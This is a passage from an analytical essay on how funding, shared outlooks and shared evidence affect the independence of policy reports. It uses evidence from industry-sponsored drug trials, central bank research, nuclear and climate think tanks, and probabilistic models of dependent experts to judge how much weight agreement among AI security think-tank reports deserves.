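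Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to have favourable results and 67 to have favourable conclusions. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They also found, from six papers, that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often. This last finding is relevant to think-tank authors because most of their work is drawing conclusions from evidence.

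Differences in quality, as usually measured, didn't explain the gap. Sponsored trials were about as good as others at keeping track of patients and assigning them to treatments, and better at blinding, which means hiding who receives which treatment. A reviewer who examined each trial separately could have approved nearly all of them and missed the skew in the results as a whole.

The review and Lundh and colleagues' journal version rely on the same searches, which end in 2015. A June 2026 medical review co-written by Lundh still cites the 2017 edition. Newer figures come from *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among trials with only industry funding, 279 of 303 (92%) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of 106 (80%) where industry shared the cost with others. Sharing the funding may have restrained the sponsors, but companies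 may also prefer to pay alone when they expect a favourable result. Both percentages are high partly because doctors cite successful trials more.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids the problem of selection by comparing trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Across trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective and was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

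Companies tested better drugs and chose weaker rivals to compare them with, which explains part of the gap between sponsored and independent research. But sponsorship still mattered when Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. Most of the remaining effect arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had rigged the trials' length, dosage or choice of patients, though they may have made other choices that the data don't record.

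The sponsors mainly changed which results doctors saw. Think tanks don't register their studies, and outsiders can't count the drafts that authors or directors have put aside.

Think tanks give advice, so the nearest medical equivalents to their reports are treatment guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, rather than trials, which report measurements. A 2020 Cochrane review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues found that such documents were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device when their authors had financial conflicts of interest (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The figure is close to the one for trials, but the design is weaker than Oostrom's. A cardiologist who already believes in a drug may both recommend it and accept its maker's invitation to speak, and Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that differences of this kind could account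 for some of the association.

### Central banks

Central banks aren't run for profit, so studies of their staff help show whether a similar gap can appear without a commercial stake. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought very large amounts of bonds to lower interest rates and revive the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) collected 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and compared those by central bank researchers with those by academics.

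All the central bank papers found that QE had a statistically significant effect on output, but only half the academic papers did. The average study estimated that QE raised output by 1.57% at its peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers put the effect 0.72 percentage points higher than papers written entirely by academics, after adjustment for country, number of authors and their experience. The central bankers' abstracts also used more positive language.

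Fabo and colleagues also found that central bank authors whose estimates were one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results are spread) higher later rose about half a rank further, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Managers also take part in the research. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that management always reviewed papers before release, and another 21% said that it often did.

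Germany's Bundesbank provides the most telling comparison because its leaders opposed quantitative easing (QE). Papers with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic papers did, the reverse of the pattern at other central banks. This suggests that researchers lean towards their managers' views and don't all share a central banker's faith in intervention. However, the result is statistically weak, and the Bundesbank may attract researchers who already doubted QE.

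Fabo and colleagues admit that economists who believe in policy intervention may choose to work at central banks, and they have no direct evidence on whether this or career pressure explains the gap. They also found no support for the idea that researchers judged their own bank's QE more favourably than another bank's, although few papers covered more than one programme. The study is therefore better evidence about affiliation with central banks in general than about loyalty to a particular employer.

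Weale and Wieladek (2023), two economists whose own research at the Bank of England was in the sample, challenged the size of the gap in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. Fabo and colleagues had used ordinary least squares, which gives extreme estimates great weight because it squares each error. Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with methods that give extreme estimates less weight. The table shows how much higher central bankers' estimates were, in percentage points, for QE worth 1% of a country's annual output. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

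| Method | Gap in peak effect on output | Gap in peak effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.152 (p = 0.06) | 0.200 (p = 0.01) |
| Median regression | 0.041 (p = 0.59) | 0.069 (p = 0.38) |
| MS regression, which also resists extreme values | 0.000 (p = 1.00) | 0.044 (p = 0.72) |

Weale and Wieladek confirmed the findings on tone and careers. In a reply also called *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) argued that the extreme estimates deserve their weight because they come from influential papers. Two of them had 741 and 316 citations, and Ben Bernanke relied on one in a speech as Federal Reserve chair. The reply also reported a gap in the same direction across the full range of estimates, though it was mostly too uncertain to be statistically significant.

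The extreme papers matter a great deal to anyone asking what persuaded policymakers, but someone counting how many think tanks agree wants to know about the typical report. For typical papers on QE, the evidence of a gap is weak. Three of the four people who first reported the gap held central bank posts, so an affiliation clearly doesn't determine what a researcher will find.

### Nuclear policy think tanks

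The closest parallel to the AI reports is *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), a study of money and opinion in nuclear weapons policy. It covers think tanks, including some behind the AI reports, and a security question that few analysts can test by experiment. Egeland and Pelopidas took the leading foreign policy and defence think tanks from a 2017 world ranking and kept the 45 that fitted the subject and published enough about their donors. They then looked for donations from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, whether their own or an ally's.

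Nuclear contractors had given to 58% of the 45 think tanks, governments had given to 91%, and 56% had taken money from both. Egeland and Pelopidas write that every think tank had at least one of these two kinds of donor, but their percentages imply that 42 did, which is closer to the "effectively all" in their abstract. RAND received well over $250 million from the US government in 2018. CSIS disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from eleven nuclear contractors in the same financial year.

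Nearly every think tank had such donors, so the survey has no comparison group and can't show that organisations without nuclear money reach different conclusions. The definition is also broad, since a gift from any NATO country's foreign ministry counts, whichever part of the think tank received it.

The evidence of influence comes instead from interviews in 2020 and 2021 with nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers. A few analysts described outright censorship. A former senior researcher at a leading think tank resigned after the director cancelled a whole project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another analyst said a previous employer had closed after its biggest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly withdrew its money because the think tank had criticised nuclear deterrence. A third had seen a funder get invited guests removed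 from an event, and said colleagues had quietly shelved work on a sensitive topic. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that such cases are fairly rare.

Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine considered it a problem for the field. One analyst, when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time". Another said that "you would of course never propose" work that went against a funder's interests or worldview. One researcher who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed country tended to avoid the most controversial subjects.

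Some grant managers wanted this result. A manager at a defence contractor hoped recipients would hesitate to contradict the company, and had little interest in the research itself. A former manager at a foreign ministry said the main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".

Analysts disagreed on whether a mix of donors helps. One thought that having several funders gave researchers more freedom. Another said that conflicting donors forced the author to water down the argument until only a banal consensus remained. If the second analyst is right, diverse funding can produce agreement, because authors choose wording that offends no donor. A call for "improved" export controls would be more likely to survive than a call for a particular licence rule. An analyst whose think tank had close ties to its main funder was somewhat reassured that the funder couldn't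 easily withdraw the money. By that reasoning, a large grant paid over several years, like CSET's from Coefficient Giving, may leave authors freer than a series of small renewals.

Egeland and Pelopidas give most weight to what they call perspective filtering, in which donors decide which people and questions get attention. One interviewee thought that donors who control the questions don't need to supply the answers. Analysts who defend nuclear deterrence may sincerely believe what they write, but they would have had less money and access if they had believed something else. Filtering therefore affects both who is selected and who stays in the field, and young analysts who learn the subject among such colleagues also hear fewer critics.

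Egeland and Pelopidas's thirteen interviews provide evidence that a list of grants could not. An analyst who admits dropping a topic to please a donor gives direct evidence of influence on what gets published. But Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through recommendations from others and didn't aim for a representative group, and people who left a think tank unhappily may have been readier to talk. The interviews don't show how often self-censorship changed a recommendation, and nobody followed the analysts before and after a grant. Egeland and Pelopidas say their evidence makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

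Egeland and Pelopidas also have their own view of such funding. Pelopidas founded a research programme that refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders, as their shorter article, *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, explains. In the main study they suggest that readers might treat think tanks with large gifts from vested interests as public relations operations. That goes further than the interviews support, since most of the analysts described leaving things out and few described writing things they thought false. A Brookings analyst, whom they quote from a 2014 newspaper interview, said more moderately that readers may not be getting a false story but are "not getting the full story".

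If AI analysts behave in the same way, the effect will show mainly in what their reports omit. They might leave out a measure because they dislike it, are indifferent to it, or fear displeasing a funder. Shared silence, for instance about a pause in AI development, is therefore weaker evidence than shared support for a measure that the analysts defend with reasons.

Among the nuclear donors, the contractors wanted sales and a better reputation, whereas the governments mostly wanted to protect a policy. The foreign ministry's former grant manager said the ministry funded think tanks to promote "a certain way of thinking" and to draw attention away from the treaty banning nuclear weapons. So a funder with no product to sell can still use grants to steer a debate. Coefficient also cares about policy outcomes, but the ministry was defending its government's existing position, while Muehlhauser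 called his own proposals tentative.

### Climate and the war in Ukraine

*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2016) relies on published texts rather than interviews, which depend on what people are willing to admit. Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, gathered everything that organisations opposed to mainstream climate science had produced on the subject between 1993 and 2013. The World Economic Forum (2015) put the total at 40,785 texts, and Common Dreams (2015) reported 164 organisations and more than 39 million words. Farrell used a computer to identify themes in the texts and matched them with data on funding.

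Some themes became more prominent among the groups with corporate money, including the claims that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is beneficial. All the groups were on the same side of the climate debate, so the difference isn't simply between sceptics and everyone else. That makes the comparison more informative than a map of grants like Weiss-Blatt's, which doesn't compare the organisations that received the funding with similar ones that didn't.

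Farrell presents the finding as evidence that corporate money influences what groups write. But the difference between funded and unfunded groups could equally mean that donors such as ExxonMobil picked organisations that already used the themes they liked. ExxonMobil had an obvious commercial stake. The motives of the other major donors, the Koch family foundations, are harder to identify because they are philanthropies whose founders have strong political beliefs as well as wealth that comes largely from an energy business.

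In the brief *Defense contractor funded think tanks dominate Ukraine debate*, Freeman (2023) found a clear correlation between arms industry funding and think tanks' policy recommendations, but said he had not tried to establish cause. His publisher, the Quincy Institute, wants a more restrained American foreign policy, so it is not neutral in this debate. Poor disclosure also makes such research harder, since over a third of leading American foreign policy think tanks reveal nothing about their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America*.

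### From drug companies to a philanthropy

A drug company can profit when a trial makes its product look better than it is. A philanthropy that wants to prevent disasters gains nothing from a bad recommendation, and wastes its money if the government adopts one. Leaving aside the Anthropic shares, the ratio of 1.27 from medicine therefore does not estimate the effect of Coefficient's grants. It is also unclear what would count as Coefficient's product. Everyone knew which antidepressant Wyeth wanted to win, but Muehlhauser had mixed feelings about chip controls, the measure on which the sampled reports agree most.

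People can also want a particular answer for reasons other than money. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) discusses loyalty to a profession, attachment to a theory, ideology and personal relationships. Its most extreme example is William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. He later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did too, and falsified data to prove it. Coefficient's grantees have done nothing like this, but the case shows how strongly belief alone can influence a researcher.

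Nobody has measured the ordinary effect of such beliefs well. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite one study in which guidelines with radiologists among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. It covered only 12 guidelines, and its confidence interval of 0.92 to 4.77 is consistent with no effect. Radiologists are also paid to read the scans, so the effect of belief is hard to separate from that of income. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues found only a small number of observational studies on the impact of non-financial interests, and other researchers have rarely replicated the results. Disclosure is also patchy, with 57% of a set of 200 clinical trials disclosing financial interests and 4% disclosing non-financial ones.

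In Oostrom's data, most of the bias came from decisions about which results to publish, and this is the finding from medicine that applies best to policy research. A think-tank director with no thought of profit can likewise hold back a sceptical draft because they honestly consider it weak. Policy work may leave even more room for this bias, because rival researchers can repeat a drug trial but cannot rerun export controls under different assumptions about China.

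### The AI safety community

Studies of the AI safety community have so far described it more than they have measured the effect of its funding. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They say that these activities reinforce one another, and that members bring the community's ideas to the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

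Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who already cares about the ethics of technology, joins a reading group, and then chooses a career in AI safety because of its discussions. The student's initial interest illustrates selection, and the later career choice illustrates influence. To separate the two in real people, a researcher would need a comparison like the one between Horizon's fellows and rejected applicants. Ahmed and colleagues didn't set out to make one, and they deliberately excluded most discussion of rival communities, such as researchers who study AI's present-day harms.

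They do show that philanthropic money helped the community grow, citing FTX's Future Fund, which gave grants to many organisations, researchers and media projects in 2022. The community carried on after the fund dissolved, which suggests that it didn't depend on that one donor. This is weaker evidence about its dependence on philanthropy as a whole, because Coefficient and others were still giving.

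Criticism has also come from inside the network. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, warns that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths while escaping its faults. At least one recipient of Coefficient's money has therefore felt able to question the habits of the field that Coefficient funds. But criticising insularity is probably safer than arguing that a policy the funder supports would do harm.

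## How much agreement among dependent reports is worth

A reader who knew exactly how grants, fellowships and job moves had shaped a set of reports would still have to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Probability theory gives a simple answer when the reports are independent, but the answer for dependent reports varies a great deal with the kind of dependence.

### Likelihood ratios

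Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A measure that is as likely to be sound as unsound has odds of 1 to 1, and a measure with a 75% chance of being sound has odds of 3 to 1. To take account of new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the measure is sound ÷ probability of the evidence if it is unsound)

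Suppose a think tank endorses a sound measure with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.4. (These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.) One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, which moves a reader from even odds to 2 to 1, or from 50% confidence to 67%. If eight think tanks endorse the measure independently, their ratios multiply to 2⁸, or 256, and the reader's confidence rises from 50% to above 99%. A sceptic who started at 10% would end up about 97% sure.

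The strength of an endorsement depends on how much more likely a think tank is to recommend chip controls if they are sound than if they are not. If it would recommend them 80% of the time either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader can ignore the endorsement. If it would recommend them 80% of the time when they are sound and 40% of the time when they are not, an endorsement has a ratio of 2 and a refusal has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third, so a refusal more than cancels one endorsement.

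However, most of the gaps in the sampled documents are omissions, which are weaker evidence than refusals. Suppose half of all authors leave a measure out because it is off their subject. An endorsement still has a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.4/0.2), but an omission has a ratio of 0.75 (0.6/0.8), so it lowers the odds by only a quarter.

Multiplying the ratios in this way is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent. Otherwise, the reader has to calculate the second report's ratio from cases in which the first report has already endorsed the measure. If the second author would then have endorsed the measure whether or not it was sound, the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 2.

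### The effective number of reports

A common shortcut is to convert the dependent reports into an equivalent number of independent ones, using a formula from the statistics of averages. Suppose n reports each estimate how many years a chip control would delay China's AI developers. The errors in their estimates all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one report's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all the reports make the same error.

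The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts. Each of the n reports contributes σ², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ² for the error they share. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent reports would have a variance of σ²/m. The two averages are equally precise when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

and m is then the effective number of reports.

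| Reports in hand | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Averaging reports cancels only the errors they don't share, so the effective number of independent reports cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. At a correlation of 0.6, eight reports are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and twelve more raise that only to about 1.6.

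In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

The formula assumes that every pair of reports is equally correlated, but authors form clusters. Suppose eight reports come from two unconnected groups of four, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group. Each group is worth 1.4 independent reports, so together they are worth 2.9, nearly twice as much as eight reports from a single group. Two reports, one from each group, are worth more than ten from a single group, which are worth only 1.6. The same arithmetic applies to reports from Schmidt's network and Coefficient's,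 to the extent that the two are separate.

Using the effective number as the exponent in the earlier calculation gives eight endorsements a combined ratio of about 6 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 3 at 0.6, instead of 256. These figures are more believable but still only a rough guide. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, whereas think tanks mostly endorse a measure or leave it out, and an endorsement doesn't reveal how close its author came to refusing. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on experts who share information, therefore works through separate examples for numerical and yes-or-no questions. The verdicts may also be more strongly correlated when a measure is unsound than when it is sound.

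The formula's most serious weakness is that it applies the same discount whatever the verdicts are, even though the pattern of verdicts can show whether something other than the measure's merits produced them.

### When unanimity counts for less

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the authors share an outlook that makes them all endorse the measure, whether or not it is sound, perhaps because one funder selected them all or because they all heard the same persuasive talk. Otherwise they work independently, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 as before. The reader can't tell which is the case.

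The probability that all n reports endorse the measure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ if it is sound and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4ⁿ if it is unsound. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

| Unanimous endorsements | Ratio if surely independent | Ratio with a 20% chance of a shared outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.7 |
| 20 | more than a million | 1.05 |

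After the third report, further agreement weakens the evidence that the measure is sound. Three independent authors will quite often all endorse a sound measure, but eight would do so only 17% of the time, whereas eight authors with the shared outlook always would. A reader who starts with even odds that the measure is sound and a 20% chance that the authors share an outlook should raise that 20% to 75% after seeing eight endorsements.

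Suppose that seven of the eight endorse the measure and one refuses. The refusal rules out the shared outlook, because that outlook would have made all eight endorse. The seven endorsements therefore recover their full ratio of 128, and the refusal multiplies it by one third, giving about 43. That is about 25 times the ratio for eight endorsements. With two refusals the ratio falls to 7, still higher than for unanimity, and with three it falls to 1.2.

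The figure of 43 depends heavily on the assumption that authors who share an outlook never dissent. The next table shows the results if each of them occasionally dissents.

| Chance that an author with the shared outlook endorses | Ratio for eight out of eight | Ratio for seven out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | 43 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 13 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.2 |

In every row, seven endorsements and one refusal are stronger evidence than unanimity, but even a 1% chance of refusal cuts the ratio from 43 to 13. One dissenter therefore doesn't prove that the others reasoned independently.

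The dissenter also has to be someone the shared outlook could have influenced. If eight insiders endorse a measure and an outsider rejects it, the rejection gives no information about how the insiders reached their view. Their ratio stays at 1.7, and the outsider's rejection multiplies it by one third, so the combined ratio of 0.6 is weak evidence against the measure. An omission is also weaker evidence than a rejection, because an author who shares the outlook may leave the measure out for lack of space.

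The model also assumes that the shared outlook is equally likely whether or not the measure is sound. This undervalues the agreement if the outlook comes from a funder with good judgment. Suppose the authors share an outlook in favour of the measure with probability 0.3 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is unsound. Eight unanimous endorsements then have a likelihood ratio of 4.2. As the number of reports grows, the ratio approaches 3, the likelihood ratio of the outlook alone, so the reader is in effect trusting the judgment of whoever chose the authors.

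*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) found the same pattern with much rarer failures. In its police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, rates based on experiments with staged crimes. In 1% of line-ups something goes wrong, for instance because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and 90% of witnesses then choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 goes wrong, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

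Gunn and colleagues connect this result with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had voted to condemn. The judges talked to one another, so the model fits them only loosely. The model also includes only two kinds of line-up, fair and badly biased. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases vary in size, and say they lacked the data for a more gradual model. If witnesses in a biased line-up still responded slightly to the suspect's guilt, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more of them agreed.

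A small chance of a shared outlook also matters for think tanks. If that chance is 1% instead of 20%, eight unanimous endorsements have a ratio of 17, far below 256.

The effective-number formula can also fail badly under the shared-outlook model. In the 20% version, the correlation between two reports' verdicts is only 0.05 for a sound measure and 0.23 for an unsound one. A reader who measured those correlations perfectly and used them in the formula would get a ratio somewhere between 4 and 18 for eight endorsements. The correct ratio is 1.7, so the reader would be far too confident.

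### Juries that share their evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each member is right with the same probability, above one half, and the members' errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. Among three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Among 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

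Hardly anyone believes large electorates are that reliable. The usual explanation is that voters' errors aren't independent, even if the voters never talk to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be correlated because voters have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same noisy room.

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extended the theorem to correlated votes. A majority can still do better than its average member if the correlation is low enough, and free speech helps keep it low by exposing people to different arguments. This is a reason to want think tanks with different sources and critics, but a majority that is more reliable than one analyst may still be far from certain to be right.

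Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, considered jurors who all see the same evidence, such as the testimony in a trial. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors helps correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but not errors caused by misleading evidence. If the evidence is misleading often enough, no jury of any size can establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

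Their model applies to analysts who all rely on the same public studies. Suppose the studies favour a measure with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.4 if it is unsound, and each analyst independently reads them correctly 90% of the time. One endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.76, two have a ratio of 1.97, and further endorsements cannot raise it above 2. After two endorsements, the reader knows almost for certain what the studies support, so more endorsements add very little.

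Shared evidence therefore reduces the value of agreement less than a shared outlook that makes authors endorse a claim regardless of the evidence. As more reports agree, the ratio rises and then levels off if they share evidence, but rises and then falls back towards 1 if they share such an outlook. Much of the agreement on chip controls may come from shared evidence, since analysts outside government have to rely on similar public information about Chinese factories.

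Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, extended this approach from shared evidence to every cause that affects several voters at once. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers can't talk to each other, but they read the same figures and make the same theoretical assumptions, so they tend to be right or wrong together. They call a problem "easy" if each adviser is more likely to be right than wrong, and "difficult" if the common causes mislead the advisers, so that each is more likely to be wrong.

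As the number of advisers grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy problems and almost certain to be wrong on difficult ones. If 80% of problems are easy, the majority's overall accuracy approaches 80%. Larger groups do better on average, provided that, for any given margin, advisers are more often competent by that margin than incompetent by it.

Without that condition, adding people can make a group less accurate. Suppose each adviser is right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, and half of all problems are difficult. A single adviser is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only half the time, because it almost always gets the difficult problems wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that education and discussion matter more than Condorcet's theorem implies, since they can make a difficult problem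 easier. Similarly, a better study of how fast China can build its own chipmaking machines could improve several reports at once, whereas more reports based on the existing studies would only repeat what those studies support.

Some dependence comes from prominent individuals whom others follow. The philosopher David Estlund argued in 1994 that opinion leaders don't necessarily destroy the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and that under certain conditions deferring to them can make voters, and so the group, more accurate. Whether deference helps depends partly on the size of the group. Suppose a leader is right 80% of the time, and voters who are right 60% of the time on their own copy the leader half the time. A majority of three such voters is right 76% of the time, compared with 65% if they ignore the leader. But a majority of a very large group of them is right only 80%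 of the time, the same as the leader, while a majority of equally many independent voters would almost always be right. Deference to a respected analyst may therefore improve the advice of a handful of think tanks, but it also reduces how much a reader can learn by consulting more of them.

### Blind and discerning followers

Philosophers have debated how much a layperson should learn when a second expert agrees with the first. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. If the guru is wrong, the followers are wrong too, so even a thousand of them agreeing adds no evidence that the guru is right.

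Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. Once the guru has endorsed a claim, a follower's ratio is the probability that the follower agrees if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time also adds none if that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

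A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert might have noticed a mistake the first one made. The second expert could have examined separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or started from the first expert's argument, looked for objections the first had missed, and accepted it after finding answers to them. The second route is common in policy research, where nobody expects a think tank to reinvent every argument it uses.

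In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He thinks the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and the examples don't persuade him either. People often choose whom to follow, and if they choose with some skill, the size of a guru's following is evidence that the guru is reliable.

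Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) illustrates it with students cheating in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning before copying it, her answer has passed a check that Anna's hasn't. Even if he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his choice gives an onlooker some extra reason to trust her. Lackey calls this kind of dependence autonomous. On her view, Chad's agreement adds nothing only if he would have copied any answer.

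Suppose a discerning follower agrees with a leader's endorsement 90% of the time if the measure is sound and 60% of the time if it is not. The follower's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 2 for an independent author's endorsement and 1 for a follower who always repeats the leader. If a leader has seven discerning followers and each checks the argument in a different way, the eight endorsements have a combined ratio of 34. If all seven make the same check and get the same result, they count as one follower, and the combined ratio is 3.

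The second case is close to the one Barnett uses against Lackey. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from the way they move their heads, and her method is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people judge by the way chickens strut, and their method is also right 90% of the time. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because only two methods are in disagreement. The people in the majority aren't copying one another, and each is as rational and accurate as Dawn. The example shows that careful, sincere experts who all reason in the same way can together provide no more evidence than one of them would alone.

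This is more relevant to think tanks than the example of the guru, because few policy analysts simply repeat what others say, but many may work through the same argument about scarce computing power.

Barnett suggests measuring dependence by predictability. If a reader could have been certain in advance that two experts would agree, their shared opinion is worth no more than one expert's opinion. Agreement that is nearly certain adds little. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a measure is worthwhile and is 95% sure that the next report will endorse it. The endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1. A reader can apply this test without knowing who funded whom, by writing down a prediction before opening the report.

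*Value of independence between experts* offers a different reason to care about autonomy: a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis. On this account, an economist who has tried and failed to refute the case for chip controls adds more than another, equally able security analyst who finds it convincing.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, readers should treat one expert's view as irrelevant to whether another holds it. They could then simply count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field are very often influenced, directly or indirectly, by the same third person. Goldman has the better case for AI security reports, given how many of their authors have worked together. His reply justifies giving their agreement less weight, but it doesn't establish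 how much less. Most of the philosophical debate leaves that question open too. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, neither side in a related dispute had estimated how much dependence harms a group's judgment.

*Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proved that dependence can make evidence stronger when the reports contradict each other or when the reader has only some of them. For example, the discerning follower, who usually agrees with the leader, refuses 10% of the time if the measure is sound and 40% of the time if it is unsound. That ratio of one quarter makes the follower's refusal stronger evidence against the measure than an independent author's, which has a ratio of one third. The reader should therefore give more weight to a former colleague's disagreement with the leader than to a stranger's.

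When a reader can't see a confidential study, an analyst who has read it still passes on some of its evidence by endorsing a measure. The analyst's tie to the study is useful here because the reader hasn't already counted the study as evidence.

### How people treat repeated sources

Officials and journalists who read these reports are unlikely to calculate likelihood ratios, so it matters whether people instinctively discount repeated sources. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested this in four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Some participants saw several agreeing accounts that each drew on a different primary source (a true consensus). Others saw agreeing accounts that all drew on the same primary source (a false consensus). Participants were equally confident in both cases, even when they had just said that a true consensus deserved more belief.

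Coady might reply that each writer who repeated the single source had some chance to reject it, so the repetition was worth something. That could justify a small increase in confidence, but probably not as much confidence as several separate sources would.

People have accounted for dependence better in other experiments. Mercier and Miton, in *Utilizing simple cues to informational dependency*, argue that people respond to some signs of dependence and miss others, depending on whether the sign was present and reliable during human evolution. In their first three experiments, participants accounted for dependence adequately when given the right kind of cue. If this explanation is correct, readers might discount agreement between two neighbours who heard the same rumour, but not between two policy reports that cite the same study. A grant disclosure on the last page would be an especially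 poor cue to dependence.

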